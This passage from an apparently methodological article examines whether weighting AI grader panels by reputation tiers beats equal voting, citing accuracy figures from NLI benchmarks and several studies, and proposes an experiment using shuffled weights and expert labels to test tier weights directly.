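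The same data also give some support for favouring good graders. On MNLI, all 32 models with equal votes reached 68.6%, while keeping only the five most accurate, an extreme form of weighting, reached 73.3%. On SNLI and AlphaNLI, the top five led by less than a point. But a tier list based on reputation would not have picked the top five on MNLI. Claude Opus 5 ranked second on SNLI and 13th on MNLI, while Grok 4.6 was the best individual grader on AlphaNLI and the worst on MNLI.

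### When tier weights should help

Tier weights should help when graders differ widely in skill on the task itself and the organisers have measured those differences. Some of the best evidence comes from models that answer questions as a group. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the average member of a group was right 65.5% of the time. Choosing the group's most common answer, with every vote counted equally, raised this to 78.1%, but the best member, which the researchers had picked using other questions, reached 84.7% alone.

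*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared equal votes with votes weighted by accuracy in 60 set-ups. Weighting added 4.4 points in the seven set-ups where accuracies differed most and 1.1 points in the other 53. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the weights were based on the same questions used for testing. In Kohli's panel, where the graders were close in skill, accuracy weights added at most 0.2 points.

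The right weights also depend on how the graders' errors are correlated. For a panel of two top-tier graders and a bottom-tier grader whose typical error is 1.7 times as large as theirs, each top-tier grader should have 3 times the bottom-tier grader's weight if all errors are independent. If the top two have an error correlation of 0.8 and the third remains independent, the right ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. If the third grader's errors also have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each of the others, it rises to about 3.3 to 1. A tier list doesn't show these correlations, so fixed weights are safest when the correlations are low.

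Tier weights should make a panel less accurate when the top tier consists of near-copies, when the tiers are close in skill, or when the tier list ranks graders in the wrong order. A simulation in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) illustrates the last case. When the weaker of two models had 18 of the 24 votes, the pair did worse than the stronger model alone, whether or not their errors were independent.

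Some mistakes can't be corrected by any choice of weights. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that a weighted vote can only return an answer that at least one voter gave. All 32 graders chose a different label from the human majority on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so every weighted vote would be wrong on those. Similarly, a weighted average with positive weights always lies between the lowest and highest scores.

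### An experiment to test tier weights directly

Organisers could settle much of this by collecting one set of votes and combining it in several ways.

1. Assign the tiers and weights from public information, and publish them before grading starts.
2. Have every grader score the same new answers alone, leaving out graders from the subject's family.
3. Have at least three experts label a sample of the answers without seeing the graders' scores.
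4. Combine the stored scores using equal weights, tier weights, learned weights and shuffled tier weights.
5. Compare each result with the expert labels, both for single answers and for the ranking of the subjects.

Organisers should use half of the labelled answers to fit the learned weights and pick the best single grader, then compare all the methods on the other half, as in the earlier test of a panel against its best member. They could also include a method like the one in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which predicts each grader's reliability on each answer.

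Tier weights can be checked by shuffling them, which means giving the same set of weights to the graders in a random order. If the tier weights do no better than most shuffles, the tier list has not identified the better graders. This check needs a large enough pool, because five graders in tiers of two, two and one allow only 30 arrangements, and the real one would score best by luck about 3% of the time. Twelve graders in three equal tiers allow 34,650.

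Comparing two voting rules on pass-or-fail verdicts requires expert labels only for the answers on which the rules disagree, because they are equally accurate on the rest. Suppose equal and tier weights give different verdicts on 5% of answers, and the tier-weighted verdict is right in 60% of those cases. Tier weights then add one percentage point of accuracy. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 200 disputed answers. The panel would have to grade about 4,000 answers to find them, but experts could label just those 200. Measuring each rule's overall accuracy would still require expert labels for a random sample of all answers.

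The choice of experts could affect the result. In Akarajaradwong and colleagues' study of law examinations, even the models that were best at answering the questions graded more like the two lenient examiners than the strict one. If most of the experts in a new test shared the models' reading of the rubric, strong models would look like better graders than they would with different experts. The organisers should therefore report results for each expert as well as for the majority.

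A first version of the test could use existing data. Li and colleagues have published the votes of all 32 graders, and Lail has released the raw scores for the three sizes of GPT-5.4. Anyone could apply the four sets of weights to either dataset without paying for new grading. A full test would still need new data, because neither dataset has expert labels for long open-ended answers.
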